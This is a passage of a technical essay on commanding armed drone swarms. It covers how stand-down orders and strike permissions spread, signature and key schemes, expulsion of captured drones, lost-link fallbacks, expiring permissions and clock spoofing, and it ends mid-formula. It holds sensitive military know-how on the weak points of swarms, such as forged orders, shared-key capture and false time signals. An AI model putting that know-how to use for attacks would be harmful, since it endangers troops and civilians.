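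A military swarm may well have two sources of orders, for example a main command post and a reserve post that takes over if the main one fails. Suppose both posts have every order up to number 6 when the link between them breaks. The northern post issues order 7, "strike the bridge". The southern post, which has learned that refugees are crossing, issues a different order 7, "no strikes on the bridge". Each drone keeps whichever order 7 it receives first and discards the other as a duplicate. When drones from the two groups meet, their summaries both show number 7, so neither requests the other's order. The conflict can last for the whole mission without any drone detecting it.

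Conflicting orders with different numbers can be worse than conflicting orders with the same number. If the northern post's permission to strike were order 9 and the southern post's later ban had a lower number, drones that held order 9 would discard the ban as outdated. Under the VarDis rules, they would also broadcast the permission to correct the sender.

Adding the post's name to the number gives "North 7" and "South 7", so drones won't mistake the two orders for copies of each other, but they still need a way to choose which to obey. A fixed tie-break, such as always preferring North, would make every drone choose the same order, but in this case it would be the wrong one. Each order can instead carry the latest number its sender had seen from each post. North's order would carry "North 7, South 6" and South's "North 6, South 7". Each order has the higher number for its own post, so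 the drone can detect that each commander acted without knowing about the other's order. It still needs a rule for what to do then.

### Letting restrictions win

A reasonable rule is that restrictions override permissions, because a late restriction usually does more harm than a late permission. A drone applies a restriction as soon as it first receives it, whatever its order number, unless it already holds an order lifting it. To lift a restriction, a commander must send a newer order that names it. Computer access-control systems often use a similar principle, called "deny overrides", in which one rule refusing access outweighs any number of rules granting it.

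The rule is easy to state exactly. Let $P$ be the permissions a drone holds that have neither expired nor been the subject of a revocation, $R$ the restrictions it has received, and $L$ the restrictions that some order it holds has lifted by name. The drone may attack a target $x$ only if

$$x \text{ is covered by some } p \in P \quad\text{and by no } r \in R \setminus L$$

When two drones meet, each adds the other's orders to its own. Drones that hold the same orders reach the same decision, even if they received them in a different sequence or received some more than once.

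Naming the restriction shows that the commander who lifted it knew about it. In the bridge example, a later order from the northern post to "strike the bridge at once" would not lift "South 7", however high its number. The northern post would have to write "South 7 no longer applies", which it can do only after learning of order 7 from the south. An order that names a restriction is therefore always newer than the restriction, even if the two posts number their orders differently.

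The rule has drawbacks. If a commander issues a stand-down order by mistake, it can keep spreading even after the commander issues an order lifting it. Drones also have to keep the lifting order as long as an old copy of the restriction may turn up, for the same reason they keep revocations. Anyone who could forge a restriction could stop the swarm, so the drones need proof that a restriction is genuine.

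Letting restrictions win does not help a drone that has not received the restriction. The swarm protocols of Pell and Willig and of Choi and colleagues treat all values or bids alike, so the case for the rule rests on argument, with little testing on drones.

A single order can tighten one rule and loosen another. Suppose the rules of engagement allow strikes on vehicles on the south road, while restriction 6 forbids them on the north road. Refugees then move from the north road to the south road, so the commander issues order 12, which bans strikes on vehicles on the south road and lifts restriction 6. A drone that receives all of order 12 applies both changes.

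Sending the two parts separately is dangerous because a drone may receive only one. A drone that receives only the new ban is not allowed to strike on either road, so it loses opportunities. A drone that receives only the order lifting the old ban is allowed to strike on both roads, which neither the old rules nor the new ones permit. The commander should therefore send both parts in one message, or the lifting should take effect only on drones that already hold the new ban.

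Some rule changes are hard to classify as tighter or looser. If the old rule required an operator to confirm each target and the new one requires two sensors to agree, software cannot determine which is stricter. The safest approach is to revoke the old permission and issue a new one, so that a drone that has received only the revocation has no permission at all.

Restrictions can also put people at risk, such as when the drones are protecting a convoy under fire. A commander can limit this harm by restricting only the smallest necessary area or class of target. Unlike a blanket "no strikes" order, "no strikes within 500 m of the hospital" still allows a drone to defend a convoy ten kilometres away.

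If four drones are approaching a defended site and a stand-down order reaches only two of them, those two should turn back. This makes the other two more likely to lose the fight, but the commander no longer wants the attack. The two that received the order should repeat it as they leave, since their teammates are probably within radio range. They should not wait for the others to confirm before turning back, because a drone that cannot receive the order cannot confirm it, and all four would then carry on.

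Standing down is more dangerous once a weapon is in the air. One drone may be guiding a weapon that another released, and if it stops guiding it, the weapon may land somewhere nobody chose. A stand-down order therefore has to mean "release nothing more", with a separate instruction for weapons already in flight, such as steering them to open ground. Planners have to write that instruction before the mission because the drone may have only seconds to carry it out.

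### Why an order is not a vote

Swarms often settle questions, such as which area most needs searching, by something like a vote. Each drone sees only a little, so by combining their observations the group can do better than most drones would alone. A new order is different because at first only one or a few drones have received it, and they are right even if all the others disagree. In the 40-drone example, about six drones would have received the stand-down order by minute 5, and under majority rule the other 34 would outvote them.

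The voter model, a standard simple model of group choice, gives the same result more exactly. At each step a randomly chosen drone copies the opinion of another. With $i$ of $N$ drones in favour of stopping, the chance that the number rises by one is

$$\frac{N-i}{N}\cdot\frac{i}{N-1}$$

When $N$ drones vote on whether to stop, the number in favour is as likely to fall by one as to rise by one, so its average never changes. The voting ends only when all the drones agree, with either 0 or $N$ in favour. If $i$ drones favour stopping at the start, the chance that all $N$ end up in favour is therefore $i/N$. This is 2.5% for a stand-down order that one drone in 40 has received, and 15% for one that six of the 40 have received. If drones pass an order on without voting on it, it eventually reaches every drone, provided that they keep meeting.

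Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) found in *When less is more* (*Science Robotics*) that a swarm that decides by voting adapts better to change when its robots have fewer communication links. They compared this to persuading friends to switch to a better bar, which works better one friend at a time than in a group chat.

Talamali and colleagues studied robots that had to agree on the best option available in a changing environment, using their own sensors and simple rules based on the voter model. They analysed the rules mathematically, then tested the predictions in simulation and with 50 Kilobots, small robots built for swarm experiments. Under all the rules they tried, the swarm generally adapted better when each robot had fewer links, whether because its radio range was shorter or because the robots were more spread out. With fewer links, a robot that has just discovered something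 new hears from fewer others repeating the old choice, so its discovery can spread among its neighbours and then further.

The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of drones that monitor a forest fire and must respond when it changes direction. News of the change comes from whichever drones happen to see it, and nobody knows in advance which of them is right. An order comes from a source known to have authority, so the drones have no reason to weigh it against the majority's view, and more links help it spread. A shorter radio range might let a voting swarm change its decision sooner, but it would slow a stand-down order. A swarm can use voting to choose where to search and still pass on orders by flooding.

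Phillip Walker, Saman Amraii, Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara and others compared the two approaches in several experiments in which a person steered a swarm through one leader robot. In *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013), each robot in the flooding version copied the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that had already done so. In the consensus version, each robot took the average speed and direction of all the neighbours it could sense. Operators had to move the swarm to a series of goal points, with and without errors in the robots' sensing.

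Flooding, in which robots pass on the leader's heading unchanged, was significantly more effective than consensus, in which each robot averages its neighbours' headings. Averaging weakens the leader's influence at every step. Suppose each robot has four neighbours and the leader turns by 90 degrees while the others fly straight on. With averaging, a robot next to the leader turns by 22.5 degrees at first, and a robot one hop further on by less than 6. With flooding, both turn by 90 degrees. Consensus had some advantages at lower speeds, and it kept the swarm closer together.

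Simulations supported the same conclusion. *Studying direct and indirect human influence on consensus in swarms* (2012) reported that consensus took much longer than flooding to bring the robots into agreement, and took an erratic amount of time when the network was very well connected. Amraii, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms*, repeated the comparison with fixed and changing networks and again found consensus much slower, though slightly more tolerant of noise. With human operators, however, sensing errors worsened both methods equally.

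*Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) tested swarms whose leaders changed during a run, with every robot guaranteed a leader within one, two or three hops. Operators reached far fewer goals with a two-hop guarantee than with a one-hop guarantee, but the difference between two and three hops was not statistically significant. Operators did just as well when the swarm sent back only limited information about itself. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) found that flooding was still better overall with several changing leaders, but consensus did better when sensing errors were large.

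These experiments concerned speed and direction, which robots can average. A stand-down order has no halfway value, so a drone that averaged it with its neighbours' permissions would have to round the result to "attack" or "stop", which is again a vote. One weakness of flooding identified in the experiments would also affect orders. Averaging dilutes a single wrong signal along with the right ones, whereas a flooded error reaches every robot at full strength. Checksums can catch accidental errors in an order, but a false order that an enemy has composed correctly would pass them, and the drones would spread it as fast as a real one.

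## How a drone knows that an order is genuine

A drone may receive an order from any neighbour, so it cannot tell whether the order is genuine by who delivered it, and relaying would spread forged orders as well as genuine ones. Strict checks can guard against forgeries, but any check can also reject a genuine order, for instance because the drone's clock is wrong or it missed a change of keys. A drone that rejects a genuine order to stand down may go on attacking.

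### Forged stops and forged permissions

Obeying a forged permission usually does more harm than obeying a forged stand-down order, for the same reason that a late restriction is worse than a late permission. This is the case for demanding less proof for stopping. Let $p$ be the chance that an order is genuine, $F$ the harm from obeying a false order and $M$ the harm from ignoring a true one. Obeying does less harm on average when

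$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If ignoring a genuine stand-down order is ten times as bad as obeying a false one, the drone should stop whenever the chance that the order is genuine exceeds about 9%. If obeying a false permission is ten times as bad as ignoring a genuine one, the drone should act on a permission only when the chance that it is genuine exceeds about 91%.

The weakness of this argument is that $p$ depends on the enemy. If drones stopped for any message with a 10% chance of being genuine, the enemy would send such messages constantly, and the chance would soon fall far below 10%. A forged stop order would also work better than a jammer, because a jammed swarm can continue on its last orders. Like any wrongful restriction, a forged stop could cost the lives of people the drones were protecting.

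Every order, including an order to stop, needs proof that an outsider cannot produce. A lower standard of proof for orders to stop makes sense only in borderline cases, such as an order with a valid signature that expired two minutes ago, or one with a single commander's approval where two are usual. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on drones.

### Checking a signature on board

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The commander keeps the private key, and every drone carries the public key, which the ground crew loads before take-off. To sign an order, the commander's terminal computes a short fingerprint of the text, called a hash, and combines it with the private key. A drone that receives the order computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits. If even one character has changed, the check fails.

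The drone checks the order's signature with a public key, without contacting headquarters, and the check works no matter how many others have carried the order. The public key cannot make signatures, so an enemy who captures a drone cannot use it to sign orders.

Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, built a system for the Portuguese Army in which an offline authority issues certificates that identify each drone, ground station and commander. The tactical commander signs credentials that state what one of them may do to another, such as whether a ground station may steer a drone or only watch its telemetry. Before the mission, each drone receives the authority's certificate, its own certificate and private key, the commander's public key, the mission's rules and two empty lists for later withdrawals. When a new credential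 arrives, the drone checks its signature, its dates, the parties it names and whether the commander has withdrawn it.

The signatures that Rebolo and colleagues used are only 64 bytes long, and a whole credential is about 145 bytes plus the text of what it permits. The military radios in their tests carried just 3.8 to 5.0 kilobits per second, but even at the lower rate, a signature adds only about 0.13 seconds to an order.

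A back-and-forth exchange takes far longer than sending a signature over such a link. Setting up a secure session between the commander and a ground station took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 16 seconds over the military radios. Two drones in the jammed 40-drone example are typically in range for about 9 seconds. If their link were as slow as those radios, they would have time to exchange a signed order but not to set up a session.

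### Old orders sent again

A recording of yesterday's stand-down order still has a valid signature, so the Portuguese system guards against replays by putting a timestamp in every message. The receiver discards duplicates and any message outside a 400-millisecond window. Over the military radios, however, a round trip took 839 to 968 milliseconds, so a one-way message probably took more than 400. The tests lost few messages, so the software presumably allows for the delay, but a strict check could easily reject a genuine order.

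A short time window for accepting messages does not suit an order that drone B carries for ten minutes before it meets drone E. To protect a carried order against replay, the signed text needs to include its mission, order number and expiry time. A drone can then reject yesterday's stand-down order because it names the wrong mission, and ignore a second copy of today's order because it has already received that number. An enemy could still replay a genuine permission to a drone that has missed its revocation. This does the same harm as a friendly drone delivering the permission late, and the expiry time limits the harm in both cases.

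### One key for the whole swarm

Many small drones use a simpler method. Their autopilots communicate in a common message format called MAVLink, whose second version can add a 13-byte signature to each message. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, one byte identifies the link, six hold a timestamp and six hold a tag. The sender makes the tag by hashing the message together with a 32-byte secret key and keeping the first six bytes of the result. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. A random guess has about one chance in 281 trillion of matching.

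The timestamp in a signed message must increase with every message on a link. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* tells programmers to store the last timestamp from each sender in one place for all channels, so that the receiver rejects a message recorded on one channel and replayed on another.

The drawback of a shared key is that anyone who can check a tag can also make one. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, points out that when a sender shares one key with a group, any member can impersonate the sender. If 40 drones share a key, capturing one exposes all 40. The manual for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, warns that anyone with access to the drone's memory card can read the key. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* also says that the autopilot accepts a new key only over a USB cable, and PX4's version of March 2026 ruled out changes while the drone was armed.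 Either rule protects against tampering but also prevents an operator from replacing a stolen key across a swarm in flight.

If each drone had its own secret key, capturing one drone would compromise only that drone. But a single order to 40 drones would then need 40 authentication tags, which take up 640 bytes at a cautious 16 bytes each, compared with 64 bytes for one signature. Drones relaying the order could not check the tags meant for others, so they would pass on forged orders along with genuine ones.

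### Publishing the key afterwards

*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes a method whose tags take little computation and can't be forged by receivers. The sender picks a last key, hashes it to get the one before, and repeats this back to a starting key, $K_0$, which every receiver gets in advance. Reversing a hash is impractical, so nobody can work out $K_2$ from $K_1$.

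In the first interval, say one second long, the sender makes its tags with $K_1$, and publishes $K_1$ after the interval ends. A receiver hashes $K_1$, confirms that the result is $K_0$, and then uses $K_1$ to check the tags it stored. A forger also has $K_1$ by then, but too late to use it. If the receiver misses the message containing $K_1$, it can compute $K_1$ from any later key. The receiver needs a clock accurate enough to tell whether a key was still secret when a message arrived.

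*TBRD* (Veara, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies TESLA to the identity messages that American rules require drones to broadcast. Compared with digital signatures, TESLA halved the size of the proof and cut the time to produce it from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have used TESLA together with signatures in regular service since July 2025.

These savings matter to a drone that broadcasts every second, but hardly to a commander who issues a few orders an hour. TESLA also fails for orders that one drone carries to another. When B meets E after ten minutes, the key is already public, so E can't tell whether someone wrote the order after the key was published. The sender could withhold the key for an hour, but then no drone could verify the order during that hour. Orders that travel by chance meetings therefore need signatures, though TESLA can protect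 those that drones receive within seconds.

### Expelling a captured drone

A captured drone cannot sign orders, but it holds its own private key, so whoever controls it can pose as a member, read the swarm's traffic, report false positions and claim targets the drone will never visit. In the Portuguese system, the commander expels a drone by asking the authority to withdraw its certificate. The authority signs a new list of withdrawn certificates, and the commander broadcasts it. Each drone that receives the list checks its signature and dates and confirms that it is newer than the list already stored. The drone then stores and rebroadcasts the new list and ends any session with the expelled drone.

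An expulsion, then, is an order that has to spread like any other. Withdrawing a credential works the same way, and the timings Rebolo and colleagues reported for it imply that it took effect on the vehicle after about 0.03 seconds over Wi-Fi and about 0.6 seconds when the commander's link used the military radios. Every machine in those tests was in contact. In the jammed 40-drone example, an expulsion order would take 21 minutes on average to reach the last drone.

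Short-lived credentials limit the damage a captured drone can do, even among drones that never receive the notice expelling it. If credentials last 30 minutes, a captured drone's has 15 minutes left on average. But renewals have to cross the same communication gaps as expulsion notices. A renewal sent 15 minutes before the old credentials expire would miss about four of the 40 drones, leaving them without valid credentials even though they had not been captured.

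The Portuguese lists of withdrawals also expire, and a drone with an expired list accepts no new credentials. After a long time without contact, it would therefore reject even a genuine grant. It would still accept a new list, which only has to be validly signed, within its dates and newer than the one on board. As a result, a withdrawal gets through more easily than a grant, though both need a signature. Rebolo and colleagues do not say they intended this.

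In *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026), only the ground station can revoke a drone's access, and an attacker who took lasting control of the station could deny service to every drone. A backup station with its own key would remove that weakness but give the enemy another key to steal.

### Group messaging with absent members

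Swarms also encrypt their traffic, usually with a key that all members share. After a swarm expels a drone, the remaining members need a new key. *Towards Reliable Service Provisioning for Dynamic UAV Clusters in Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes a scheme in which each drone rebuilds the new key from the other members' responses. This takes as many pieces as there are members, so one drone that doesn't respond could delay the change for the whole swarm.

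Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard for encrypted group chats, arranges members in a tree so that one member can change the group's key without encrypting it separately for each of the others. In the best case, a change for 40 drones takes about six encrypted pieces instead of 39. *Utilizing the Messaging Layer Security Protocol in a Lossy Communications Aerial Swarm* (Dietz, Davis and Hale, 2023) reports tests of MLS in simulation and on real drones. *Securely Scaling Autonomy* (Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of seven software libraries for MLS and for joint signatures, on computers and over simulated networks. It concludes that MLS can handle swarm-sized groups, although one library, from Cisco, slowed down too much as the group grew. In its tests, MLS was much faster and more resilient when it only handed out keys and other software encrypted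 the messages.

Intermittent contact remains a difficulty. MLS needs a service to deliver messages to the group, as *Secure Group Key Agreement on Cyber-Physical System Buses* (2026) notes, and the official advice is to remove members who stay silent for long, because their old keys weaken everyone's security. Fondevik, Hale and Tian object that this penalises devices that routinely work where they cannot transmit. The effect could be more serious for an armed swarm. If the swarm removed D and E after an hour behind the ridge and changed its key, they could no longer read an encrypted stand-down order, even if another drone passed it to them. The simplest solution is to sign stand-down orders but not encrypt them, though a listening enemy may then learn that the attack is off.

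Researchers are adapting MLS to broken links, with space communications as the main example. *BPSec-MLS* (Tian and Westland, 2025) and *QUIC-MLS* (Dowling, Hale and colleagues, 2025) both deal with connections that have long delays. *Distributed MLS* (Xue, Lukefahr and Hale, 2025) proposed letting members send messages without first agreeing on a common state for the group. This would suit islands well, but the draft standard lapsed in April 2026.

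### Approval by several commanders

An enemy can also obtain a commander's private key, or a commander can make a mistake. A threshold signature guards against both by requiring, for example, any two of three commanders to sign. It relies on secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 7, and a dealer hides it in the line $f(x) = 7 + 3x$. The three commanders receive the values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore $f(0) = 7$, while one point alone fits every possible secret. Real systems use very large numbers, and in schemes such as FROST, which Rochford and colleagues tested, the commanders sign jointly without putting the key together. The drones check one signature of ordinary size.

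Waiting for commanders to respond delays the order. For illustration, the table below assumes that each of three commanders takes two minutes on average to respond and is in contact 80% of the time, and that an enemy has a 5% chance of stealing any one share. It also treats the commanders as independent.

| Approvals needed | Average delay if all are in contact | Chance that enough are in contact | Chance that a thief can sign |
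|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 40 seconds | 99% | 14% |
| Two of three | 1 minute 40 seconds | 90% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 51% | 0.01% |

A sensible rule would require two approvals for a permission and one for a stand-down order. Requiring only one approval for a stand-down order leaves a 14% risk of a forged one, but it saves a minute on a genuine one and makes it more likely that a genuine one can be issued at all. Lifting a stand-down order should take two approvals, because it has the effect of a permission.

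### Members that withhold orders or lie

Signatures prevent a hostile drone from inventing an order, but not from withholding one. It could even pass on permissions and drop the revocations. The best protection is to have other routes for orders. If ten of the 40 drones in the jammed example dropped every order, the other 30 would still spread an order among themselves in about 26 minutes on average, instead of 21. In the valley, where everything for D and E goes through C, a hostile C could cut them off completely.

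Swarm-robotics researchers have studied robots that send false reports. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) simulated 20 robots that had to agree on how much of a floor was white. The correct answer was 75%, but up to seven hostile robots always reported zero. When the robots simply averaged their estimates, one hostile robot made the others' result more than 10 percentage points worse. A method that discards extreme values coped with about three hostile robots. Both methods failed against a single robot that kept inventing new identities.

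The third method used a blockchain, a shared log that every robot copies and none can secretly alter. A robot had to deposit tokens with each report and got them back only if the report was close to the group's estimate. False identities had no tokens to deposit, so the method withstood them, but in one test with seven robots sending false reports, its average error was still about 20 points.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested the idea again with 24 real robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. The median error stayed below 2.2 points when nine of the robots were hostile, and below 3 in simulations of up to 120 robots with a quarter of them hostile. The method even worked with eight robots so spread out that they were out of contact with each other most of the time.

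In simulations in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), robots that lied more carefully had more success against the 2023 method. They reported values just inside its tolerance and slowly dragged the estimate down. The paper's alternative lets robots vote each other out. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers may vote only after contributing a set number of valid readings, and requiring ten instead of one led to fewer wrongful removals. Even so, the swarm removed some honest robots, and against the careful liars about a third of its members remained hostile.

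These methods can help a swarm decide whose sensor reports to trust, but they could do harm if they were also used to confirm orders. The 2023 blockchain needs a majority of the robots to agree on each new entry, so in a 40-drone swarm an isolated group of fewer than 21 could not confirm a stand-down order. The blockchain also used about 17 kilobits per second per robot in the largest simulations, more than three times what the Portuguese radios could carry.

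Voting on suspects could also stop a stand-down order from spreading. The first drone to receive the order turns back while the others fly on, so software that judges members by their behaviour, as *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) recommends, might mark it as faulty. A drone should therefore accept a correctly signed stand-down order even from a member that the swarm has voted out.

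## What a drone may do while out of contact

A drone that has lost its link follows instructions loaded before take-off. These must cover both where it flies and whether it may still attack, because a drone flying home can still be armed and authorized to attack. Autopilot developers publish detailed settings for the flight path, but far less is public about the rules for using weapons.

### Recognising a lost link

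Ground stations send drones a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and a drone treats the link as lost when the heartbeats stop for long enough. The multi-rotor version of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot like PX4, waits five seconds by default, according to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*. If the drone has never connected to a ground station, missing heartbeats do not trigger its fallback behaviour.

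A five-second delay suits a pilot flying one drone nearby. In the jammed 40-drone example, it would make nearly the whole swarm start its fallback behaviour almost at once, because each drone meets another only about every two and a half minutes, for about nine seconds. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* suggests a longer delay for long-range flights, so that brief breaks do not trigger a response. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), written for designers of American military drones, recommends that a drone be able to distinguish a planned loss of contact from an unexpected one. If planners know that D and E will spend 12 minutes behind the ridge, the two drones should not return home after ten minutes without contact.

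A swarm also needs a rule about whose messages count as contact. If messages from teammates counted, D and E would never detect that they had lost their operator, because they can always reach each other. The heartbeat must therefore come from the operator's station, though other drones may relay it. Each heartbeat also needs a sequence number or timestamp, so that drones don't mistake an old one still circulating inside an island for a new one. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software already relies on heartbeats from one chosen ground station, according to its *Plane Failsafe Function* page. It can also treat the link as lost when the radio reports that the station no longer receives the aircraft, even if the aircraft still receives the station. That setting may not suit a swarm, because a drone that can receive but not reply can still obey a stand-down order.

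### What each fallback behaviour risks

PX4 ranks its fallback behaviours from least to most severe: no action, warning, hold, return, land, disarm and flight termination. If two faults occur together, it takes the more severe response. A drone set to return when it loses contact with the pilot's controller, and to land when it loses contact with the ground station, will land if it loses both.

A jammer gains least when a drone continues its mission. The ArduPilot autopilot can ignore a lost link while a drone flies a pre-planned route, and PX4 can do so in flight modes that the user selects. CODE's aircraft went further, replanning while keeping the commander's objectives. A drone that continues may act on outdated orders or fly away. The Department of Defense gives the example of a drone that would keep flying out of range because nobody had programmed any return points.

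Holding means hovering or, for a fixed-wing drone, circling. PX4 holds for a set time before most of its other responses, so that the user can notice the problem and take over. Holding works well during a short burst of jamming, but badly when a ridge blocks the signal, because waiting won't clear the obstruction. Meanwhile the drone burns fuel over a place where the enemy may already have seen it. The drone also needs a rule for when to stop holding. In one case in the American guide, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped, and its preset safe state left it spinning until it ran out of fuel.

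Some drones can move to regain the link. ArduPilot's fixed-wing version circles first when it loses the pilot's radio signal, partly because turning the aircraft may help it pick the signal up again. Behind a ridge, climbing works better. If the crest is 2 km from the operator and 100 m higher, a drone 1 km beyond it needs to be about 150 m above the operator for a clear line between the antennas. Climbing from 50 m at 5 metres per second, it gets there in 20 seconds. But the extra height exposes it to air defences and to any jammer the ridge was blocking. The drone could instead fly back to where the link last worked, as in Corbett's reconnaissance example, though a jammer may cover that place by then.

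A drone that loses contact commonly returns to its launch site. In a NASA study of how air traffic controllers manage drones, Fern et al. simulated procedures then in use, drawing partly on a flight manual for the MQ-9 Reaper. In one, the aircraft turned back to base a minute after losing its link. The small Skydio X10 first continues its automated task, or hovers if a pilot was flying it by hand. It returns and lands when a timer, which the operator can set, runs out (Skydio, 2024).

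A returning drone comes back within range of its operator, so a stand-down order can reach it. However, it can also lead an observer to the launch site, and it may bring an unused weapon back to friendly troops. To return, the drone also has to know where it is. If PX4 loses its global position as well as its link, it tries to land, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. An enemy who jams both the link and satellite navigation can therefore make a drone land where it is instead of returning.

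A drone that lands where it is may come down on a busy road or at an enemy position. Whoever picks it up gets its private key and perhaps its explosives.

In autopilot software, "disarm" means stopping the motors, not disabling weapons. A multi-rotor drone disarmed at 120 m would hit the ground a little over five seconds later. Flight termination switches off all the controllers and moves the outputs to preset positions, which can release a parachute. Both are last resorts, for when crashing on the spot is better than flying to an unknown place. The Department of Defense suggests that planners may choose a safe zone in advance for the drone to move to or crash in.

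The fallback can fail. On 31 January 2017, soldiers training in Arizona lost contact with an Army Shadow reconnaissance drone just after launching it. The software should have brought the drone back or kept it circling until it regained the link. Instead, the drone turned sharply right and flew to Colorado, where a hiker found it in a tree 623 miles away, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017). Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told The Register that a soldier who got lost on the same base would not keep walking to Colorado. Fortune (2017) gave the drone's normal range as 77 miles, which is probably the reach of its radio link, because the Associated Press (2017) reported that it could fly for eight or nine hours. The Army had searched for the drone without success and concluded that it had probably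 crashed near the base. The Shadow carried only cameras and a laser pointer.

Makers and operators also choose different fallbacks. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* identifies this as a problem for air traffic controllers, who cannot predict what an aircraft will do. A swarm of drones from several suppliers would have the same problem, with some holding position, some landing and others flying home through the group.

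### Why a swarm should not return all at once

Flying home is usually the cautious choice for one drone, but it can be dangerous when a whole swarm does it at once. If jamming cut off all 40 drones in the example at the same moment, and each flew straight to the centre of the square at 30 metres per second, all of them would arrive within four minutes. At the busiest moment, one would arrive every 2.7 seconds, and any at the same height could collide. If they shared one landing site and each landing took 30 seconds, the last drone would land 20 minutes after losing contact. PX4 can turn a drone back when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to get home and land, plus a margin. That calculation doesn't include time spent queuing, so drones that turned back with little to spare could run out of power while waiting.

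The mass return would also break up the mesh. If C loses contact with the operator and turns back, D and E lose their only path to the others, and their own timers start. A convoy that the swarm was protecting would lose all its cover within seconds. Friendly air defenders might mistake 40 silent drones flying towards them for an attack. But the converging drones would come back into range of one another, so a stand-down order that any of them had received would spread quickly.

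Planners can remove most of the danger before launch, without relying on radio. They could assign eight drones to each of five landing sites and stack them 20 m apart in height. Each stack would occupy 140 m of airspace above its site, and all eight drones could land in four minutes. The drones could also leave at different times, each holding and relaying until its turn. The Department of Defense recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission.

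An operator would also face up to 40 warnings at once. PX4 has a hold setting that skips the alarm when a manually flown drone loses its controller. It is intended for cases such as one ground station running several drones. Skipping the alarm keeps the screen readable, but it could hide a drone with a serious problem.

### Permissions that expire

Holding, climbing or flying home does not cancel a drone's permission to strike, so it may still attack while doing so if its software allows it. The Department of Defense recommends that a drone go into a safe state after it has unexpectedly lost contact for a set time. But it defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable in the circumstances. For example, it considers "weapons armed" unsafe in storage but safe when engaging a target. Planners therefore have to specify what happens to the weapon as well as to the aircraft.

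As a safeguard, the guide recommends requiring two messages before a weapon fires, one to arm it and one to fire it, and adds that "both messages should not originate within" the launching drone. This could mean that neither message may come from the drone, in which case a cut-off drone could never fire. It could also mean only that the drone may not send both, so the operator could send the arming message while the link works and the drone could supply the firing message later. The second interpretation is safe only if the arming message expires.

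The Department of Defense recommends that each human-confirmed target have an expiry time suited to the mission. It also asks designers to consider setting a time of validity for every safety-related command and limiting how long an undelivered message remains valid.

Expiry puts a ceiling on the damage from a stand-down order that never arrives. Let $r$ be the time left on the permission when the commander issues the order, $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the drone's clock runs behind the commander's, and $f$ the flight time of the weapon. The last possible impact comes after

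$$t_{\max} = r + \varepsilon + f$$

A commander might stand the swarm down four minutes into a 15-minute permission. If a drone's clock is one second slow and its weapon flies for 40 seconds, the last impact can come 11 minutes and 41 seconds after the order. Designers can remove the flight time from this delay by forbidding the drone to release a weapon that would land after the permission expires, but the drone then can't fire during the last 40 seconds of its permission.

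The ceiling holds only if the signed order states a fixed time of day when permission ends. If a renewal instead said "15 minutes from receipt" and B carried it for ten minutes before meeting E, E would have permission until 25 minutes after the commander signed it. A drone that later received it from E would have permission for even longer.

Drones may pass on a renewal but must never create one. If D and E could extend each other's permissions, they could fly behind the ridge with permission to strike until their fuel ran out. The signatures described in the last section prevent this.

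A person also has to decide on each renewal. If command software sent one every three minutes until someone switched it off, cut-off drones would stay armed while headquarters was still working out that something had gone wrong. If the gunship crew at Kunduz had been given authority to fire for only 15 minutes from the first shot, that authority would have expired about three minutes after MSF's call reached headquarters. The command had not grasped the mistake by then and might well have renewed the authority, but someone would have had to consider whether to.

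Restrictions should not expire in the same way. A no-strike area around a hospital has to last until a commander lifts it or the mission ends. Otherwise, a drone that stayed out of contact long enough would be allowed to attack the hospital.

### Clock drift and false time

Drones need a clock to know when a permission has expired, but ordinary clock errors hardly matter. The quartz crystals in cheap electronics typically drift by about 20 parts per million, or a tenth of a second over a 90-minute flight. A crystal that drifted five times as much would be off by about half a second.

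A false time signal is far more dangerous. Drones commonly set their clocks from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can imitate. If a false signal set the clock back by an hour, a 15-minute permission would last 75 minutes. Setting the clock forward would end every permission early, which would do less harm but would disarm the swarm.

The drone can detect a false time signal by comparing any new time with its own crystal clock, which it set from a trusted source before take-off. If the clock can be wrong by at most half a second after 90 minutes, a correction of ten seconds must be false. The limit has to apply to the total correction since take-off, or a false signal could repeatedly move the clock by half a second. A drone whose computer restarts in flight loses track of the elapsed time and should have no permission to strike until it receives a new one. This fits the American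 guide's recommendation that systems start up in a safe state.

### How long a permission should last

A short permission limits what a cut-off drone can do, but it also lapses more often on drones whose orders have not changed. Suppose the commander offers a renewal every $i$ minutes, each permission lasts $L$ minutes from signing, and a drone misses any given renewal with probability $q$. If the misses are independent, the drone is wrongly without permission whenever it has missed all of the last $L/i$ renewals, which has probability

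$$q^{L/i}$$

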